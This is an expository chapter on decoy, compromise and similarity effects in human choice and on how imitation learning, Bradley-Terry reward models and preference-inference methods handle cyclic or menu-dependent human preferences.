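The experiments on cycles offered two options at a time. To find menu dependence, researchers compare people's choices from menus that share two options but differ in a third. In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted, but a marketing experiment contradicted it five years later.

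### The decoy effect

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had two attributes, and the target and its rival were each better on one of them. This was one of the menus:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating out of 100 |
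|---|---|---|
| Rival | $1.80 | 50 |
| Target | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $3.00 | 70 |

The decoy costs more than the target and is no better, so there is no reason to buy it, although it has a higher rating than the rival. Only about 2% of choices went to decoys.

Different groups of students saw different menus. One beer's share rose from 43% to 63% when its decoy was on the menu, and the other's rose from 57% to 75% when its decoy was. Across the six products and several kinds of decoy, the target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. These increases violate regularity, and therefore IIA. The effect was weaker within individuals. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the targets' share was 53%, compared with 56% before. Huber and colleagues thought many students had repeated their earlier answers.

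The decoy's effect depended on its position. A $3.00 beer stretches the range of prices on the menu, which could make the 80-cent gap between target and rival look smaller. Decoys that stretched the range on the target's weaker attribute raised the target's share by 13 points on average. But stretching the range further did not increase the effect, so a smaller-looking gap can't be the whole explanation. Decoys placed between the target and rival on the target's stronger attribute raised the target's share by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

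### The compromise effect

A third option can also increase another option's share even when neither of the other options is better than it in every respect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that an option would gain share when it became the middle one, because someone unsure which of two attributes matters more can justify choosing an option that offers some of both. He tested this on 372 students. In one product category, everyone could choose a $350 or a $299 television, and the third was either better and more expensive than both or worse and cheaper than both. The shares of the two extreme televisions are calculated by subtraction.

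| Television | Picture quality | Share when the third option cost $503 | Share when the third option cost $146 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $503 | 100 | 26% | not offered |
| $350 | 85 | 51% | 43% |
| $299 | 80 | 23% | 48% |
| $146 | 65 | not offered | 9% |

The odds of choosing the $350 television over the $299 one were about 2.2 when the $350 television was the middle option and 0.9 when it wasn't. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires these odds to be equal. Across five product categories, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle one, and the difference was significant in nine of 11 cases.

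These television shares do not break regularity, though. Regularity requires only that, if people had chosen from just the two shared televisions, at least 51% would have taken the $350 one and at least 48% the $299 one. Those figures total 99%, so both conditions could hold. The compromise effect often leaves regularity intact because the added option is appealing enough that some customers choose it.

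Simonson removed that competition in another category by listing a third battery that nobody could buy. The two on sale were a 12-hour battery with a 2% chance of corrosion and a 14-hour battery with a 4% chance. The 12-hour battery was chosen by 66% of people when the unavailable battery made it the middle option, and the 14-hour battery by 60% when it was in the middle instead. If an unavailable battery counts as part of the menu, regularity would require at least 66% to choose the 12-hour battery and at least 60% to choose the 14-hour one when only those two are listed, which is impossible because the shares add up to more than 100%.

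### The similarity effect

A new option that is neither clearly worse nor more extreme than the existing ones tends to take customers from the options it resembles. This is the similarity effect, as in the café that added a second tea. The effect violates IIA but not regularity.

In 1972 Tversky explained this pattern with a model called elimination by aspects. A chooser picks one feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. Suppose "coffee" and "tea" are equally likely to come up first in the café. She then chooses coffee 50% of the time. The rest of the time she discards coffee and is left with two teas she likes equally, so she chooses each tea 25% of the time overall.

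The model always satisfies regularity, so it can't produce a decoy effect. The target has every attractive feature the decoy has, so any feature that would keep the decoy from being eliminated also keeps the target. The decoy is therefore never chosen, and adding it doesn't change the other options' shares. But in the experiment by Huber and colleagues, adding the decoy raised the share of the option most like it. An existing option loses share when a similar new option is a good substitute for it, but can gain share when the new option is plainly worse.

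### Why a decoy might help the target

One explanation is that people compare options two at a time and give more weight to comparisons between similar options. The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, which Jennifer Trueblood, Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote introduced in 2014, is a model of choice based on this idea. In an invented example, the target phone scores 6 for screen and 4 for battery, the rival scores 4 and 6, and the decoy scores 5 and 3.

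The model compares each phone with each of the others on each attribute and multiplies every difference by a weight that shrinks as the difference grows. In this simplified version, the weight is ½ for a difference of one point, ¼ for two points and ⅛ for three.

| Comparison | Screen | Battery | Total without weights | Total with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target minus rival | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
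| Target minus decoy | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Rival minus decoy | −1 | +3 | +2 | −0.125 |

Without the weights, the target and rival both beat the decoy by two points, so the decoy gives neither an advantage. With the weights, the target gains one point from the comparison, while the rival loses ⅛ of a point because its one-point disadvantage on screen now counts for more (−½) than its three-point advantage on battery (+⅜).

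Each phone has a tally of evidence that starts at a random level and rises in a straight line, and the person chooses the phone whose tally reaches a threshold first. A tally's average speed is a constant plus the phone's weighted total, and its actual speed varies randomly from one choice to the next. With only the target and rival on offer, both totals are zero and the person chooses each phone half the time. Adding the decoy raises the target's average speed and lowers the rival's. If the person seldom chooses the decoy itself, the target's share rises above half. This violates regularity, and a random utility model with fixed tastes cannot produce such a violation.

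The model needs the attributes expressed as numbers and doesn't account for how the options are displayed. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest extending it to assume that people also pay more attention to comparisons between adjacent options.

Simonson preferred to explain these effects by people's need for reasons to justify their choices. Someone torn between two beers can justify picking one by pointing out that it is plainly better than a third, whatever anyone thinks about price and quality. To test this, he told some students that their class would evaluate their choices and promised the others confidentiality. The decoys shifted shares by about 17 points more among students who expected to be judged. Expecting to be judged made almost no difference to the compromise effect, so a need for reasons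 explains the decoy results better than the compromise results he had used it to predict.

### Pictures, tastes and words

Nearly all the early demonstrations described every attribute with a number. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) argued that the decoy effect largely depends on this. It reported 38 studies, many with products that people could taste, touch or see. In one, people sampled cherry Kool-Aid, grape Kool-Aid and sometimes a watered-down grape. A decoy effect would have raised the normal grape's share when the watered-down drink was included, but its share fell from 53% to 39%.

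Some experiments kept the options the same and changed only how they were displayed, and the decoy effect appeared only with numerical displays. In one, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. The decoy was a 28% chance of $30, which is worse than the $33 gamble because it offers less money at the same odds. When the probabilities were printed as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the probabilities were shown on a shaded wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. Choices between televisions gave a similar result, with a decoy effect when picture quality was given as a numerical rating but not when it was shown with sample pictures.

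Frederick and colleagues also repeated well-known experiments and failed to reproduce their results. In one, people chose between six dollars and a nice pen, with a plain pen as the decoy. In the original experiment, adding the plain pen raised the nice pen's share by ten points, a rise that was only marginally significant. Among 518 picnickers, adding it lowered the nice pen's share from 33% to 30% when the question was about giving up the money, and from 38% to 32% when they were simply asked to choose. The picnickers' choices were hypothetical, whereas some of the original participants received what they chose. Still, the pen experiment is only weak evidence that decoys work, though it illustrates the idea clearly.

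In the same year, Yang and Lynn reported similar failures. They tried pictures, verbal descriptions and familiar brands, for example offering Coca-Cola and Sprite with a lesser-known cola as the decoy. Like Frederick and colleagues, they found the effect mainly when numbers described the options.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of these tests could not have produced the effect. As Rath and colleagues summarise it, a decoy will do little if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, can't easily see that the decoy is worse, differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. Some of the new decoys were indeed easy to dislike. Frederick and colleagues, for example, had used spoiled fruit, and a mouldy apple might put people off apples rather than make a fresh one look good. Simonson made a similar point about decoys that taint the target.

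This reply explains some of the failures, but not all. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues tested choices between films, taking care to meet all the reply's conditions, and the decoy had no effect. Rath and colleagues propose that such experiments missed a further condition, which is that the decoy must lose clearly to the target in a direct choice, but not to the rival. For example, a wide and a tall rectangle may have equal areas, with a decoy that is a slightly smaller version of the wide one. Someone judging by area will see that the decoy is smaller than both, so it gives neither an advantage. Rath and colleagues found a decoy effect with star-shaped figures, designed so that the decoy lost much more clearly to the target than to the rival, in an arrangement where rectangles produced none. These conditions make the effect more credible as a fact about how people compare options, but each one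 reduces the number of everyday menus on which to expect it.

Numbers do not seem to be essential to the decoy effect, either. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed people photographs of olive oil in a large, expensive bottle and a small, cheap one. The decoy was another large bottle at the same price, but only partly full. It raised the large full bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and a partly full small bottle raised the small full one's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. When the pictures differed in qualities such as colour, the decoys reduced the target's share. Brendl and colleagues conclude that a decoy effect is more likely when people can perceive an attribute as an amount, as they can with the level of oil in a bottle but not with the difference between red and green. They regard such attributes as neither necessary nor sufficient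 for the effect. The distinction fits most of the failures with tastes and brands, but it does not explain why the shaded wheels failed, since they also show amounts.

### The 2025 registered report

Hasan and colleagues tested which features of the display matter. Their study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data, and publication did not depend on the results. Of the 2,293 participants, 1,996 chose from menus of three options, with choices including highlighters, laptops and apartments. The researchers varied the order of the options, whether they were described in tables or bar charts, and whether each option had its own row or column. This gave 24 combinations.

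They measured the target's relative share, which is its share of the choices that went to either the target or the rival:

relative share = target choices / (target choices + rival choices).

Each option was the target for about half the people who saw it and the rival for the other half. If 70% of people prefer laptop X to laptop Y and decoys do nothing, the target's share is 70% when X is the target and 30% when Y is, which averages to 50%. An average above 50% is therefore evidence of a decoy effect.

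The target's relative share was about 60% overall. It was significantly above 50% in 23 of the 24 combinations and 54.4% in the other. Numerical tables produced a stronger effect than bar charts (62.3% against 58.2%), but the order of the options mattered more than the format. The relative share was 66.1% when the decoy came first, the target second and the rival third, but only about 56% or 57% when the rival separated the target from the decoy. People probably notice more easily that the decoy is worse than the target when the two are side by side. Whether the options were arranged in rows or columns made no difference on average, contrary to an earlier study.

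These results show that the effect isn't confined to numbers, but they don't refute Frederick and colleagues' broader argument. A bar chart displays two amounts precisely, unlike tasting a drink or reading a review. The effect also varied between products. Two products reused unchanged from an earlier experiment produced large effects, as they had before. The three with new attribute values gave relative shares of about 57% in charts and 59% in tables, and when the researchers analysed these three alone, the effect was significant in only 11 of the 24 combinations.

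### Relative and absolute shares

A decoy can raise the target's relative share (its share of the choices that go to either the target or the rival) without raising its absolute share (its share of all choices). Suppose people split evenly between the target and the rival. When a decoy is added, 45% choose the target, 30% the rival and 25% the decoy. The target's relative share rises from 50% to 60%, which violates IIA, but its absolute share falls from 50% to 45%, which is consistent with regularity.

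The meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* pools 23 papers with 29,538 observations on the decoy, compromise and similarity effects, and separates relative shares from absolute shares. All three effects had a robust influence on relative shares, but the decoy and compromise effects changed absolute shares only weakly. The evidence that the menu shifts people's preference between two options is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adding an option makes people choose an existing one more often. The meta-analysis also reports that nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one very specific way, and that leading models make different predictions for other arrangements.

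An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found a similar division. Decoys violated IIA throughout, but they violated regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Decoys for cheaper, lower-quality brands took share from the rival but usually added none to the target. Exceptions include a $1.90 beer in Simonson's experiment, whose share rose from 31% to 43% with a decoy. In the paper's own large experiment on two populations, one reproduced the pattern and the other reversed it.

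Hasan and colleagues mainly report relative shares, but their design also allows a check on regularity. If regularity holds for two options X and Y, X's share when X has a decoy can't exceed P(X, Y), its share when only X and Y are offered, and Y's share when Y has a decoy can't exceed 1 − P(X, Y). These limits add up to 100%, so the target's absolute share, averaged over the two menus, can't exceed 50%. The 1,996 people made 23,952 choices from menus of three, and the analysis of relative shares used 22,524 of them, which leaves about 6% for the decoys. The target's relative share was about 60%, so its average absolute share was about 60% of 94%, or 57%. This violates regularity by about seven points, rather than the ten that the relative share suggests.

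### Real purchases

In most of these experiments, participants did not buy anything. In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 menu effects, published in 129 articles in leading marketing journals since 1982. At least some participants paid for and received what they chose in only 7% of the tests. Seven tests (2%) took place where people were really shopping or consuming. Four of those seven were of the decoy effect and two were of the compromise effect, and each effect was significant in at least one of its tests.

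Paying seems to change the decoy and compromise effects in opposite directions. In the studies that Lang cites, the decoy effect was larger when people spent their own money than when they only imagined doing so. The compromise effect was smaller in two such comparisons and no different in a third. Hypothetical choices can therefore understate or overstate menu dependence. Businesses offer similar menus, including newspaper subscriptions with an apparent decoy and air fares in three tiers, but that doesn't show that the menus work. Frederick and colleagues tested a well-known subscription menu twice, on 515 picnickers and on about 2,000 web users, and found no decoy effect.

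Lang rates the practical relevance of the decoy and compromise effects as high, the top grade in the review. The grade depends on whether at least one significant result exists under each realistic condition, such as real payment or the freedom to buy nothing. Failed tests don't lower the grade, and journals are less likely to publish them. The rating is therefore evidence that both effects can occur in real purchases, but it doesn't show how often they occur or how many customers change their minds.

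### Comparisons of text

People who help train a language model usually compare passages of text. One answer may be more accurate and another friendlier, and nobody scores either quality. The closest human evidence comes from two experiments by Frederick and colleagues that described quality only in words.

In one experiment, 200 people read short descriptions of Italian restaurants. The target had good food and curt waiters, its competitor had ordinary food and flawless service, and the decoy was meant to be a worse version of the target. An earlier, smaller study had found that such a decoy raised the target's share of choices from 38% to 61%. In the new experiment, the share went from 47% to 49%, which was not a significant change.

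The other experiment used orange juice. When quality was shown as a number, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 26% to 56%. A follow-up with 517 people replaced the numbers with phrases such as "faint processed-orange taste", and the target's share was 26% without the decoy and 22% with it. Asking people to score the descriptions before choosing did not restore the effect.

Human judgements of ordinary prose are therefore likely to contain a weaker and less regular decoy effect than choices from tables. Exceptions might include passages full of numbers, such as a list of flights with prices and times, and near copies, where one answer repeats another with an obvious mistake added, so that readers can easily see which is worse. These are guesses from experiments on much shorter descriptions, and a flawed copy might also make readers doubt the original. But they give a standard for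 judging a language model. A decoy effect on numerical menus would match the human effect where it is strongest, while an equally large effect on prose would go beyond what people have shown.

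## The argument that imitation copies inconsistency

People's choices sometimes form cycles, and more often they shift when a third option appears. The argument that an imitator will behave in the same way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human choices contain systematic cycles and menu effects.
2. The training data record them.
3. A learner that minimises prediction error reproduces the choice probabilities in its data.
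4. So the learner reproduces the cycles and menu effects.

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a test of language models for cognitive biases, starts from a short version of this argument, that models learn to replicate the patterns in human text and so tend to reflect human-like biases. The first premise is more likely to hold for menu effects than for cycles, since few people repeat their cycles on most gambles. It is also more likely to hold for tables of numbers than for prose. The other two premises can fail in several ways.

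### What prediction error rewards

The third premise rests on how training scores a prediction. Suppose a model gives probability q to a person choosing A over B. Its penalty is −log q if she chooses A and −log(1 − q) if she chooses B. If people choose A with probability p, the average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This is lowest when q = p, so the model does best by matching people's choice rate on each question. The formula doesn't compare one question with another, so it doesn't penalize answers that form a cycle.

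A model gains more by learning a strong cycle than a weak one. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. A model that predicts 60% has an average penalty of 0.673, using natural logarithms, and one that predicts 50% has a penalty of 0.693, a gap of about 0.02. If people make each of these choices 90% of the time, the gap between predicting 90% and predicting 50% is 0.368, about 18 times as large. A model with limited capacity or few examples could easily miss the weaker cycle.

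A model's choices can also be more reliably cyclic than those of the people it learned from. If it has learned the 60% cycle and developers set it to always give its most likely answer, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

### What the data leave out

A system that learned only from pairwise comparisons would have no menu effects to copy. Pairwise data can also miss cycles. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which annotators compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A reward model fitted to those comparisons ranks A first and C last, even if people would have preferred C to A.

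Pooling many people's choices can create a Condorcet cycle, but it can also weaken or cancel one. Suppose, roughly as with Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, that 19% of people cycle in one direction, 7% cycle in the other, and the remaining 74% split evenly on every pair. In the pooled data, each link of the more common cycle then has a probability of 19% + 37%, or 56%. If the two directions were equally common, each link would be at 50% and the pooled data would show neither cycle.

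A language model does not have to pool everyone's choices, though. It predicts each word from the text before it, so if that text shows what sort of person is writing, the model can predict that sort of person's choices. Cycles that cancel across the whole population could then survive in its predictions for particular groups.

Text also often criticizes biased choices, which might teach a model to avoid them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, looked at this for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, the abstract of a paper on loss aversion and then offered them bets on a coin toss. When the abstract reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o's choices implied a ratio of 1.79. When the abstract reported a ratio of 1.07, GPT-4o's ratio was 1.04, and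 with no abstract it was 1.09. Qwen's ratio moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. The models copied the bias even though the research described it as a bias.

However, the prompt instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, which is nearly an instruction to choose as the people in the abstract had. Another of the experiments avoided this problem. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer 12 to 11, so this preference doesn't show which currency people like. Both models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when the prompt described people giving up money to have them. The bias shrank when following it was expensive. These experiments show how a model responds to a report in its prompt, and training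 on many such reports could have a different effect.

### What a learner smooths away

A learner may also fail to reproduce a cycle in its data. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed a simplified neural network that learns which of two items ranks higher. Its prediction combines the difference between the items' scores with a memory of that pair. Without the memory, the network would give every item in a cycle the same score.

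For a pair in the training data, the prediction is

m × y + (1 − m)(r₁ − r₂),

where y is 1 if the first item ranked higher in the data and −1 if the second did. For any other pair, the prediction is just r₁ − r₂. The weight on memory is m = α / (α + 1/c). Here α measures how far the network represents a pair as a whole rather than as two separate items, and c is larger when training puts less pressure on the network to keep its weights small.

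In a cycle of three, the scores are equal, so the prediction is m × y. Cheng and Lippl give 0.15 as a typical value of α for a common type of small network, which makes m 0.6 if c is 10 and only 0.13 if c is 1. The network still gets each link of the cycle right, but by a smaller margin, so random variation is more likely to reverse its answer.

Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models, with one to four billion parameters, to predict the likely winner between two sports teams or two poker hands. Most results followed a single order, but a few formed a loop. The models generally extended the order to new pairs within the ordered sections. They were less reliable on the loop, and some got parts of it wrong more often than chance.

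These small models learned facts about winners, not preferences, but the theory still suggests a limit on what imitation can copy. The simplified network can memorise cycles in the comparisons it was trained on, but it ranks options transitively when it has to infer a new comparison. To produce cycles with new gambles, a language model would have to learn something more general from people, such as Tversky's rule of ignoring small differences.

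There is also direct evidence that some models don't reproduce human choice probabilities. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of GPT-4o and other models with a large set of human decisions. The models treated people as more rational than people are, both when simulating them and when predicting their choices. Developers train systems like GPT-4o in several stages, so this result can't show whether imitation or later training is responsible.

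Even when a model's overall choice rates match people's, the reasons may differ. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) studied choices between options whose payoffs are learned from experience. The models' overall choices resembled people's, but they came from a strong bias towards the most recent outcomes, which made the models respond to events very differently from people.

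### A chooser made of three voters

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, worried about inconsistent choosers well before these tests. Discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, led to a toy model of a chooser for testing methods of learning people's values. The chooser contains three subagents, each with its own ranking of the outcomes. If one option beats all the others on at least two of the three rankings, the chooser takes it. Otherwise it picks at random from all the available options.

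Suppose the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In pairs, the chooser always takes A over B, B over C and C over A. No mixture of orderings could produce a cycle this reliable. When all three options are on the menu, none beats both of the others, so the chooser takes each a third of the time. Adding C to a menu of A and B thus raises B's share from zero to a third, which violates regularity. The toy chooser has both inconsistencies that the experimenters looked for in people.

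Under the proposed test, a system that has learned from the chooser should not bring about one outcome when it could have brought about another that all three subagents prefer. Perfect imitation fails this test. For example, adding an option D just below A in every ranking gives A-D-B-C, B-C-A-D and C-A-D-B. There is still no overall winner among the four options, so the chooser picks at random. It takes D a quarter of the time, and so would an exact imitator, even though every subagent prefers A.

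### Overseers who contradict themselves

Inconsistency can also enter through the judgments that a system learns to satisfy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an overseer who trains an AI agent by rewarding its actions. He argued that no human judge can compare outcomes in a globally consistent way, and that we can hope at most for a judge who is right in obvious cases and noisy in complicated ones.

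Asking for numerical ratings makes this worse. In Christiano's example, an overseer judges how a cup of coffee will affect Alice's life by estimating her happiness a year later, first with the coffee and then without it, and subtracting. Each estimate is so uncertain that the errors are much larger than any difference the coffee makes. Christiano's first remedy is to have the overseer compare the two actions directly and say how much better one is than the other. The errors should then depend on the size of the difference, which is small, rather than on everything else in Alice's life.

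Comparisons can still form a cycle, so the second remedy turns them into a game. Two agents each propose an action, and each agent's reward is how much the overseer prefers its proposal to the other's. Whatever one agent gains, the other loses. When neither can do better by changing its strategy, neither will propose something unambiguously worse than another action it could think of.

This game passes the test that imitation failed. If the overseer judges pairs by the votes of the three subagents, and every win counts equally, the agents end up proposing A, B and C a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors. Neither agent proposes D, because it beats B but loses to A and C. The game doesn't determine which of A, B and C is best, but it prevents the cycle from leading to an option that nobody would defend.

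A simpler idea is to point out the contradiction and ask the overseer to resolve it. This works for a few recorded answers, but it is harder once training is under way, because the earlier rewards have already changed the agent. If the latest judgment is the correct one, developers would have to go back to an earlier version and retrain it with the corrected rewards.

### Inferring what people want behind their errors

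A more ambitious hope is that a system could work out what people want despite their errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values.

They studied false beliefs and temptation rather than cycles. Their model allows for people who prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, such a person changes her mind and takes the $100. The model considers many possible choosers, each with certain preferences, beliefs and biases, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

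P(chooser | actions) ∝ P(actions | chooser) × P(chooser).

In one example, a person looking for lunch goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, she takes a long route that avoids passing a donut shop. Under a model that allows only for random error, her choices imply that she prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues can account for the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café.

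Neither figure is far above one half, so the example is better evidence that such an inference is possible than that it is reliable. The inference also depends on which errors the researchers chose to include, since a system that did not represent temptation could not have inferred that the detour was a way of avoiding it.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that inferring what people want from their behaviour requires some assumption about their errors. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which includes all her biases and turns R into her behaviour, p(R). Even an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would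 produce the same behaviour.

Tversky's employer, for example, ignored small gaps in intelligence scores and so chose applicant X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Each row below gives an explanation that fits all three choices perfectly.

| What she wants | Where she goes wrong | Whom to hire from all three |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y, then Z | Z over X | X |
| Y, then Z, then X | X over Y | Y |
| Z, then X, then Y | Y over Z | Z |
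| Z, then Y, then X | X over Y and Y over Z | Z |
| Nothing; she follows a fixed rule | Nowhere | No answer |
| To make exactly these three choices | Nowhere | No answer |

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both what the person wants and how she pursues it, in any explanation that fits, leaves her behaviour unchanged because the two reversals cancel, and the program is barely longer. In the table, reversing the first row this way gives the fourth. The last two rows are also simple, because any program for a full explanation already generates the behaviour, and a short addition can make that behaviour a fixed rule or a goal in itself.

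Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these, since it must specify which behaviours are biases and how strong each bias is. This part is a conjecture, and a good objection to it is that an explanation can contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour. If the true explanation were the shortest, Occam's razor would favour it over those in the last two rows. Another part of the objection is that the same reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe.

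The reversed explanation is still a problem. Physicists can ignore two minus signs that cancel, because the predictions are the same. But a system acting on someone's behalf takes the reward function out of the explanation and tries to maximise it, so a reversed sign could lead it to do the opposite of what she wants. An imitator avoids this problem because it only needs to predict her behaviour, but it also copies her mistakes.

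Extra assumptions can break the tie. If the employer has a genuine ranking of the applicants, that rules out the last two rows. If she also makes as few mistakes as possible, that rules out the fourth, but the first three remain tied. If she instead wants the most intelligent applicant and wrongly overlooks every small gap in the scores, only the fourth row is left, and two of her three choices were mistakes. Both assumptions about her errors are plausible, but they are incompatible. In Tversky's story the scores were also unreliable, so ignoring a small gap may not have been a mistake.

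Narrower problems need weaker assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who repeatedly choose between two actions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences consist only of how they trade off two kinds of mistake. An observer can identify these preferences exactly, even if the people don't decide optimally.

One could also ask people which of their own choices they consider mistakes. *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes counting something as a bias only if the person would agree to call it one. It retells a joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry on learning that there is also cherry. Most people would not want to choose like that. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy also changes her choice when a larger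 slice is added, and she would probably stand by it. The way a system words its questions can also influence the answers. And the student who saw his own cycles in Tversky's experiment agreed that he had made a mistake somewhere, but that admission doesn't show which choice to correct.

People nevertheless often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Language models may learn some of these assumptions from text, since Liu and colleagues found that the models' inferences from other people's choices closely match human inferences. But the assumptions are not universal. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

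## What fitting a single score does to inconsistent choices

A model trained to imitate human choices can reproduce a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, because its training doesn't require those choices to be consistent with each other. A reward model gives each response a single score, which puts the responses in order. If the human comparisons contain a cycle, the fitted scores must contradict at least one of them.

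### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A, B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

The formula gives two responses with equal scores a 50% chance each of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a random utility model in which each response's utility is its score plus an independent random error. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. People can therefore contradict themselves under this model, but only because of random noise around one fixed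 order.

If most choices between A and B favour A, the model can match them only with r(A) > r(B). A cycle would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible for the same reason that no utility scale fits the ornament boxes. The formula also limits how strong each preference can be. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals r(A) − r(B), and these differences cancel around a loop:

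log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. Each log-odds is about 0.41, so the three add up to 1.22, but a Bradley-Terry model requires them to add up to zero. The best-fitting model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which replaces the cycle of preferences with indifference.

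### A worked example

When the cycle is less even, the model gets some majorities backwards. This happens, for example, if developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, and A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time.

Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If r(A) rises slightly, the log-likelihood changes in proportion to A's actual wins minus its predicted wins:

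[0.9 − P(A, B)] + [0.4 − P(A, C)].

At the best fit, A, B and C each have as many predicted wins as actual wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves a version of this result that includes the small penalty on large scores that developers often add.

Counting each pair as one comparison, A has 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 wins, C has 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and B has 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Since C wins exactly half of its comparisons, its score lies midway between the other two. Write r(C) = 0, r(A) = d and r(B) = −d. A's total then requires

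1 / (1 + exp(−2d)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 1.3,

which gives d ≈ 0.417.

| Pair | People's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |
| C over B | 40% | 60% |

The fitted order is A, C, B. It contradicts two of the three majorities, since most people prefer C to A and B to C. Any ranking has to contradict at least one majority, but A, B, C would contradict only one.

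Maximum likelihood doesn't choose that ranking because it picks the scores that best predict individual choices, regardless of how many majorities they get right. A's 90% win over B is strong evidence that A's score is high and B's is low, and the two 60% majorities are too weak to outweigh it. If developers required B to score at least as high as C, the best fit would give B and C equal scores. Those scores would predict people's choices slightly less well, with an average prediction penalty of 0.663 instead of 0.652.

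Further training can magnify such an error. In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies the odds of producing C rather than B by exp((r(C) − r(B)) / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. If β is 0.1, the gap of 0.417 multiplies those odds by about 65, even though 60% of people prefer B.

Whether losing the cycle is harmful depends on what caused it. If people made mistakes on some of the pairs, a score based on all of a response's comparisons may be closer to what they want than their answers on any one pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive but uses Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation to them.

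### One ranking for each prompt

A reward model scores a response given a prompt, so its scores must be transitive only among responses to the same prompt. It can therefore reproduce a cycle in human preferences when the comparisons in that cycle are made under different prompts.

Suppose users ask an assistant to choose between Tversky's gambles in three separate prompts: "a or b?", "b or e?" and "e or a?". If the annotators approve of answers that match their own choices, and those choices form a cycle, the reward model can score "a" above "b" on the first prompt, "b" above "e" on the second, and "e" above "a" on the third. These scores don't contradict each other, because each answer is scored separately for each prompt.

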